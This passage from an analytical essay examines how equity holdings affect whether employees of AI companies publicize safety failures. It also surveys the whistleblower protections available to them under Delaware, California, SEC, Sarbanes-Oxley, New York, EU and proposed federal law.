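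The three may not have been able to sell their vested shares. If the two-year holding rule that Moneywise described in 2025 still applied in 2026, any of them hired since October 2024 would have left without a chance to sell. They would still need the company's permission to sell, and would take some risk by criticizing it in public.

The researchers worried about their former colleagues as well as themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they wrote that people at OpenAI were now afraid to work in ways that had been "integral" to the company until the previous week. Wang said the message to everyone still there was that they could be next, "without being told why".

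Even a justified dismissal can have this effect if colleagues can't see the evidence. The engineer in the earlier example, with $3 million in vested equity and $2 million unvested, put her chance of dismissal at 30%. If seeing three colleagues dismissed raised that estimate to 40%, her expected cost of publicizing a failure would rise by $200,000, twice what she expected to lose from a 2% fall in the share price. OpenAI could help show whether its staff have become more cautious by publishing how many concerns they raised under their own names before and after October.

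Dismissing a critic also leaves her with less money to lose by speaking out. Once the engineer has lost her unvested shares, the expected cost of publicizing the failure falls from about $850,000 to $210,000, made up of $60,000 from the lower share price and $150,000 from the small chance of a clawback. This may be one reason Aschenbrenner, Kim and the three researchers all made their most public statements after losing their jobs, though by then they also had reputations to defend.

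### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Fortune (2026) reported. He was worried about the future, and told Axios that a company under pressure to race might "skip steps in the oversight process", but he did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a failure. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China, which he sometimes found excessive, helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

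He left after four months, and employees have to stay for six before any equity vests. He has not said publicly how large his grant was. If it was worth $4.8 million and vested over four years, or $100,000 for each month of work, he would have given up the $600,000 due to vest at six months, including $400,000 for work he had already done. He would have lost the other $4.2 million even if he had resigned the day after that first vesting, so speaking in September instead of November cost him much less than the whole grant.

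However, he may have expected the shares to rise. According to The State of AI, when he resigned, bankers were discussing a valuation for Anthropic of up to $2 trillion, about twice its May valuation, and a listing a few days before the midterm elections on 3 November. His first shares would have vested at about the same time.

Coxon has equity in OpenAI. It has presumably vested, since he no longer works there, but he still needs the company's permission to sell it. He criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic, though as an OpenAI shareholder he could have profited from a warning that damaged only Anthropic. If governments responded to his criticism by slowing down the whole industry, his shares would probably lose value. He has not disclosed how many he has, so it is unclear how much they reduced the risk he took by resigning.

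Politicians quickly took notice. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's City Council, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on AI safeguards on 5 October (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making AI systems act as people intend, was among the colleagues who publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns. The lead also acknowledged that the company had no clear solution for superintelligent systems, according to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). As a senior employee, the lead presumably had far more equity at stake than a recent recruit, but was unlikely to lose the job for speaking out because the company's leaders had long discussed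 such dangers in public.

### People missing from the record

The people in the table who raised specific problems lost their jobs. Most had raised them inside the company or in the course of their work. Coxon gave a general warning and left by choice. This fits the idea that companies tolerate general warnings more readily than specific complaints, but the pattern comes from only seven people, and the companies either deny punishing anyone for speaking or have not responded to the claim.

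None of the seven is a current employee who openly gave a newspaper proof of a hidden failure, the kind of disclosure that equity seems most likely to discourage. Perhaps the risk deters everyone, or perhaps few employees ever have such proof. Others may disclose failures anonymously. Somebody gave Kelsey Piper OpenAI's exit papers in 2024, and somebody presumably told The Information about the technique behind Astra. A source whom the company never identifies may keep her job and her shares, so a list of named critics leaves out the people who lost the least by disclosing.

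Successful reports inside a company are also missing from public accounts. Suppose 100 employees raise a serious concern in a year, and their company dismisses five of them. Newspapers will write about the five, but few readers will hear about the other 95. An employee who reads those stories may think that raising a concern usually ends in dismissal, when the chance was one in 20, and she might stay silent as a result.

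But the record can also make speaking out look safer than it is. As with the fraud whistleblowers at other companies, the people who expected to lose the most had the strongest reason to keep quiet, so those who did speak may have been unusually secure, with savings or another job waiting.

People who resign also differ from those who stay. They may be more pessimistic about AI or less attached to the company, and they will lose their unvested equity whatever they say when they leave. Outsiders often have to guess at their motives, since an unexplained resignation might reflect a safety concern, a better offer or exhaustion. When several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo suspected that they shared his fears but could not speak for all of them, according to Fortune (2024).

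Especially little is known about equity. Only two people in the table, Aschenbrenner and Coxon, have holdings about which anything is known. Neither had any vested equity in the company he was leaving, so both known losses were of unvested equity. Coxon has not said how much OpenAI equity he still holds. Their cases can't show how someone with $40 million in vested shares would behave. The best-documented case of someone with vested equity at stake is still Kokotajlo, who expected to lose vested units when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers but got to keep them.

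### Why forfeited money makes a warning more credible

Coxon expected some people to dismiss his warning as advertising. He wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt", and he could point out that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Most people who raise an alarm about their employer wait until their money is safe, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. The article gives no figures, but Axios observed something similar about researchers who had left Google over safety after years there, presumably with vested stock.

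Giving up money is persuasive because an insincere person would be less willing to do it. Suppose an audience thinks there is a 50% chance that a critic believes her own warning, and that 20% of sincere critics but only 2% of insincere ones would give up $600,000 to speak sooner. If she gives up the money, the audience should raise its estimate of her sincerity to about 91%. If she keeps it, the estimate should fall only to about 45%, because most sincere people would keep it too. Audiences are therefore wrong to treat a critic's shares as proof of bad faith.

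Forfeiting money is good evidence that Coxon sincerely believes the claims about extinction, but the claims may still be wrong. A failed test result would better help an outsider judge the danger, even if the person who disclosed it had kept every share.

Coxon's warning had already spread widely when Axios reported that he had left before his equity vested, so the money can't explain its reach. Giving up the equity may have helped him later, when politicians and journalists were deciding whether to take him seriously. When Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", The State of AI treated it as part of a familiar genre of safety resignations. But Coxon's warning was also blunter, and it came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies' systems.

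If audiences do reward sacrifice, they can end up favoring critics who know less about the company. A recruit who leaves before any of her equity vests gives up all of it, but she has had only a few months to learn how the company works. Someone who has run its safety tests for four years knows much more, but most of her equity may have vested. She would then forfeit less of it by resigning, and would have to give away her vested shares to make the same impression. One participant in the online discussion of Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic thought he might have done better to avoid its equity for this reason, but was less sure that doing so would have improved Carlsmith's judgment.

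Confidence also affects when people speak out. A researcher who is certain that AI will kill everyone by 2030 has little reason to wait two months for her shares to vest. An evaluator who thinks a strange test result has a one in five chance of pointing to a serious fault might sensibly run more tests and speak after her equity had vested. Her warning would be better supported, but some people would take it less seriously because she had kept her equity.

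## Whether law now protects an employee's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo kept his vested units because OpenAI backed down, so no court had to decide whether the company could have taken them. A company's power over its employees' shares depends mainly on contract law, which usually upholds whatever the employees signed. Whistleblower laws can override a contract, but each covers only certain people and certain disclosures. American whistleblower laws rarely mention equity, so an employee with most of her wealth in shares may need a judge to decide whether a phrase like "back pay" includes them.

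### Whether a company may cancel vested equity

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and American companies often choose Delaware law for their equity agreements. In 2024 Delaware's Supreme Court twice sided with companies that wanted to withhold or take back equity pay. Both cases concerned people who had left to work for a competitor, and neither involved criticism of the company.

Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial company, withheld payments from six former partners who had joined competitors. The sums ranged from under $100,000 to over $5 million, according to Justia's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie*. The partners had agreed to forfeit the money if they competed, but a lower court called this condition an unreasonable restraint on trade. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision, reasoning that the partners were free to choose between competing and keeping the money.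 Under this "employee choice" doctrine, a court enforces the forfeiture like any other contract term, without asking whether it is reasonable.

Unlike the partners, Robert Rutledge had already received the money at stake in his case. He managed a plant for LKQ, which sells recycled car parts, on a base salary of $109,000. LKQ also gave him restricted stock units, on condition that he return the stock or the proceeds if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He resigned in 2021 and joined a competitor shortly afterward. LKQ demanded the proceeds of eight years of stock awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the shares had vested and he had sold them.

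The Seventh Circuit asked the Delaware Supreme Court whether the Cantor Fitzgerald ruling applied to a case like *LKQ Corporation v. Rutledge* (2024), and the Delaware court said it did. The Seventh Circuit then held that forfeiture-for-competition clauses are enforceable, according to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Rules Forfeiture-for-Competition Clauses Under Delaware Law Enforceable* (2025). LKQ's clawback reached further back than the one OpenAI threatened.

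A company could argue that the same reasoning applies to a former employee who can choose between criticizing it and keeping her shares. The court based its decision on a general respect for contracts and worried that employers would offer fewer benefits if judges did not enforce the conditions.

She could argue that the court thought a forfeiture for competing did the public little harm because the employee could still work for the competitor, whereas a forfeiture for criticism keeps information from the public. Delaware judges can refuse to enforce a contract when a stronger public interest is at stake. The doctrine also assumes that the employee left voluntarily, which makes it much less useful to a company that has dismissed someone. Finally, the court left open whether a clawback could be "so extreme in duration and financial hardship" that an unsophisticated employee had no real choice.

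Kokotajlo's case might have tested that last exception. Rutledge had to avoid competitors for nine months, while OpenAI wanted Kokotajlo to refrain from criticizing it for life. The units were most of what Kokotajlo's family owned, and he had earned them under a contract that did not disclose the release's terms. But he resigned voluntarily, and a judge might consider an AI researcher a sophisticated party. A Delaware court would probably be more willing to enforce a clear, short-lived forfeiture provision for leaking secrets than a lifelong ban on criticism that the company revealed only when people left.

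Losing the shares may not free a former employee from her other promises. North American Fire dismissed an executive for cause after learning that he had set up a competing business. Under his agreement, he automatically lost both his vested and unvested units, according to Fisher Phillips' *Employers Get a Win on Enforceability of Equity-Linked Restrictive Covenants in Delaware*. A lower court dismissed the company's attempt to enforce his remaining promises, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in February 2026. It reasoned that enforceability depends on whether he received something of value when he made the promises, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Rules Restrictive Covenants Survive Forfeiture* (2026) reported. By the same logic, an engineer who lost her shares for leaking one document could still be bound by her promise to keep others confidential.

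### The California wage argument

Most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in California, where an employer may not take back wages it has already paid. An employee can't sign this protection away. If vested shares are wages, a company would find it very hard to cancel them, even if the equity agreement allows it.

In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), a stockbroker had chosen to take 5% of his pay in discounted company stock that vested after two years. He resigned before then and lost both the stock and the pay he had put into it. The California Supreme Court agreed that the stock was a wage, but held that he had not earned it because he had not stayed for the two years. The ruling confirms that a company may let unvested shares lapse. It also helps employees whose shares have vested, who have met the condition and can argue that they earned the wage.

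In *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024), the California Court of Appeal held that stock options are not wages, because an option is a right to buy shares whose future value nobody can know. The court also treated the earlier remark about restricted stock as a non-binding side comment. Anthropic's staff held much of their equity in options when the company listed, so many of them could not rely on the wage argument. An employee who has exercised her options and owns the shares would probably be in a stronger position.

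The Skillz case is also a documented example of a private company canceling vested equity. In January 2018 Gautam Shah, a finance director at the games company, forwarded a confidential business report from his work email to his personal email. Two days later, Skillz dismissed him for cause and voided all his options, including about 60,000 that had vested. An executive told him that in such cases the company "takes back all the options".

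Shah sued Skillz for breach of contract, and the jury awarded him about $11.6 million, which the trial judge cut to $4.4 million, according to Proskauer's *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024). The appeal court raised the sum to $6.7 million. Skillz wanted the options valued as of Shah's dismissal, when it was still a small private company. The judges instead used the share price after its listing and lock-up, because that was when he could first have sold freely. AI companies have grown so fast that the same approach could make canceling someone's options very expensive.

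However, Shah waited more than six years for that ruling, and he could not claim punitive damages because options are not wages. He won only because the jury thought Skillz had no right to void his options. Skillz's equity plan defined "cause" to include a material breach of the confidentiality agreement and any act "injurious" to the company. An engineer who gave test results to a newspaper would find it much harder than Shah did to persuade a jury that she had neither materially breached the agreement nor injured the company.

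### The rule against impeding reports to the SEC

Under Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, nobody may "impede an individual from communicating directly with Commission staff" about a possible violation of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding, according to the text quoted in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Charges Privately Held Company for Restrictive Separation Agreements* (2023). Sayidali and colleagues note that a company can break the rule just by imposing an agreement that restricts contact with the SEC, even if the agreement silences nobody. They add that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 financial year, and that one ended in an $18 million penalty.

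The rule applies to private companies too. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced charges against Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company with 236 employees. Monolith's separation agreements let departing staff file complaints with government agencies and take part in investigations. But staff had to give up any reward for doing so, according to the law firm alert *Think Because You Are a Private Company*. Troutman Pepper's *SEC Charges Privately Held Monolith Resources for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rules* (2023) reports that the company agreed to change the agreements and pay $225,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

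On 1 July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's agreements showed "systemic violations" of federal law. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2024) quotes their four main allegations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
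- They had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- They had to waive the payments that Congress intended as an incentive to report.

The last allegation resembles the charge against Monolith, so the complaint was plausible. No resulting penalty against OpenAI is publicly known. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues discussed the SEC's record under this rule without mentioning any action against the company, and they would presumably have mentioned one. The SEC often closes inquiries without an announcement, so the lack of a known penalty doesn't show that it found the agreements lawful.

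Even a successful complaint would have done little for employees' equity. The SEC can fine a company and make it rewrite its contracts, but the rule gives employees no right to recover lost shares. Monolith's penalty was less than a seventh of the $1.7 million that Kokotajlo expected to lose. The rule also covers only reports about securities law. An engineer could use it if her company had lied to investors about a safety test, but not if the company had truthfully told them that the test revealed a danger.

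Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan took up the complaint in a letter to Sam Altman on 8 August 2024. A week earlier, OpenAI had told other senators that it had voided its non-disparagement terms and that its employee handbook banned retaliation. Warren and Trahan asked whether the handbook or the employment agreements would prevail if the two conflicted, which matters because a company can usually rewrite its handbook at any time. They also asked how many reports the company's hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who made one.

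Two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI asking for answers within two weeks, but their letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reply.

### What a listing adds

Staff gain a further protection when their company goes public. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. It has covered Anthropic's employees since November 2026 but does not cover OpenAI's, because OpenAI is still private.

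Engineers at xAI can use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act through their parent company, SpaceX, because Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. They would have had more trouble under the original text. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026).

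An employee who wins is entitled to whatever relief will "make whole" the employee, including her old job. For someone with $2 million in unvested shares, getting the job back could matter more than any payment, because her shares would start vesting again. Gitau and colleagues consider this standard broader than the remedies in newer laws, although they describe the case law on unvested equity as thin and contested.

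Misleading investors about an AI safety failure can be fraud, though the failure itself usually is not. If Anthropic falsely told shareholders that a model had passed its safety tests, an engineer who reported this to the SEC would have a good claim to protection, provided the failure was important to investors. Her claim would be weak if the company had released a risky model and disclosed the risk. Anthropic's prospectus warned of risks as extreme as human extinction, and the more a company discloses, the harder it is for an employee to argue that it misled anyone. But a general warning that something might go wrong does not entitle a company to hide a failure that has already happened.

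Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not protect people who go to the press. In 2011, in *Tides v. Boeing*, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two auditors Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper. The auditors believed they were exposing violations of the act, but they had told a reporter rather than anyone the act lists.

### California's law on frontier AI

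California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law written for the developers of the most capable models. It forbids them to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to act. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports.

The danger must meet a threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify. The final law covers staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An evaluator would qualify, but a product engineer who came across the same test results might not. The law provides for court orders against retaliation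 and payment of a successful employee's legal fees, but it contains no provision on shares.

SB 53 may help employees more by closing the gap that Jacob Hilton described in 2024, when OpenAI could break its own safety rules without breaking any law. State law now requires large developers in California to publish a safety framework and follow it.

An older statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects employees who report violations of any law, either inside the company or to a government agency, as LawAI explains. It isn't limited to safety staff or to catastrophes. A product engineer who reports that her company skipped a test its framework requires could therefore be protected even if SB 53's own whistleblower terms don't cover her. If the company punishes her within 90 days of the report, California law presumes retaliation, although the company can try to prove otherwise.

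### The federal bill

No US federal law specifically protects employees of AI companies. The closest is a Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons introduced with four colleagues in May 2025. LawAI traces the bill partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers.

The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to the public. The last category matters most because it includes lawful conduct and has no 50-casualty threshold. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem.

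Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. No other federal whistleblower law has them, and a company could cite almost any response, however superficial, to argue that the employee was not protected. Suppose an engineer warned that a model could help with biological weapons, and her managers held one meeting before releasing the model. She would have to prove both that the danger was real and that the meeting was an inadequate response.

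An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. The bill also bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". A former employee could argue that this ban covers canceling her vested shares or keeping her out of a tender offer. But the bill never mentions equity, and a court might read the phrase more narrowly.

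How much a dismissed employee recovers depends largely on whether back pay includes shares. Suppose the engineer in the earlier examples, who earns a salary of $300,000, is illegally dismissed, loses $2 million in unvested shares, and is out of work for a year. If the court counts only her salary, double back pay comes to $600,000, or 26% of her $2.3 million loss. If the court also counts $1 million in shares that would have vested during that year, she receives $2.6 million, which is more than she lost.

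Gitau and colleagues think the present wording probably allows employees to recover both vested and unvested equity, but they propose naming equity explicitly so that nobody has to rely on that interpretation. They also argue that a payment of $600,000 would hardly deter a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock pay. Sayidali and colleagues suggest a one-sentence amendment that would expressly define clawing back equity as a form of retaliation.

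In mid-2026 the bill was still in the Senate committee that received it in 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, usually in December. But efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled by 1 October, when *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

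A new federal law could reduce employees' protection. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were also negotiating a broader bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. If those laws included SB 53, Californians would lose its whistleblower terms and the rule that makes it illegal for a company to violate its own safety framework. The federal law would need terms at least as strong to make up for the loss.

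### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower protections. Employees there have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice causing it is lawful. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct.

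An evaluator in New York therefore already has much of what the federal bill would give her. She can sue to get her job back and to recover lost wages and benefits, though she would face the argument over whether shares count as wages or benefits. Most of the leading developers' American staff work in California, so New York's law helps few of them.

European Union law gives employees more protection. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, its main law on AI. The directive's definition of retaliation includes almost any unjustified work-related loss, which should cover a canceled share grant or exclusion from a tender offer. Once an employee shows that she made a report and suffered a loss, the employer must prove that it had another reason for its action.

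The directive also protects people who go to the press about breaches of EU law, under the conditions that OpenAI's policy describes to its European staff. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a dangerous practice that is legal in California may be illegal in Europe. An engineer in OpenAI's Dublin office might be protected for making a disclosure, while a colleague in San Francisco could lose her job and her unvested shares for making the same one.

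### An engineer who goes to a newspaper

Suppose the San Francisco colleague is the engineer in the earlier examples, who has $3 million in vested equity and $2 million unvested. She works for a private AI developer that has cut its safety testing from six weeks to one. The company has broken no law and has told investors the truth, and its published framework sets no minimum testing period. She believes the model could help someone make a biological weapon. She gives the test schedule to a newspaper, and the company dismisses her.

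| Law | Does it protect her? | What would have to be different |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | No | She reports a violation of law to an agency or inside the company |
| SB 53 | No | She reports a catastrophic danger to officials or inside the company, and her job includes managing such risks |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | She tells the SEC about a securities violation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | Her company is listed, and she reports fraud against shareholders to officials or a supervisor |
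| Federal AI bill | No, and it is not yet law | She reports the danger to officials, Congress or the company, which fails to respond appropriately |
| New York whistleblower law | No | She works in New York and tells a supervisor or a public body |
| EU directive | No | She works in the EU, the practice breaches EU law, and she meets the conditions for going public |

She would almost certainly lose the $2 million, because the shares had not vested and, after the *Schachter* ruling, she could not claim them as earned wages. None of the laws protects her disclosure, so the dismissal was probably legal.

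Her vested equity is safer, but how safe depends on its form and on the contract. If she holds options under a plan like Skillz's, the company can void them by alleging that she breached her confidentiality agreement, and arguing that they are earned wages would not help her. If she already owns shares, the company can take them back only if the contract allows it, and she could argue that they are earned wages. The company could more easily exclude her from the next tender offer. She would then have no whistleblower claim, and she could sue for breach of contract only if the company had promised to include her.

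She would have done much better to take the same schedule to California's attorney general. A biological weapon could easily kill more than 50 people, so SB 53 would protect her if her job included assessing such risks. Earlier she put the chance of dismissal at 30%, so its expected cost was $600,000. If she thought she had an even chance of recovering the $2 million in court, the expected cost would fall to $300,000, before legal fees and perhaps years of waiting. The share price would also be unlikely to move unless the report became public.

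If she told both the attorney general and the newspaper, the company could say it dismissed her for the leak. SB 53 requires the company to prove this to a high standard, but a leaked confidential document is strong evidence.

The attorney general might also read her report and do nothing. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect employees who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Such protection has some precedent in the United States, although they call it unprecedented. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights. But he worked for the government, and the law that protected him doesn't cover employees of private companies.
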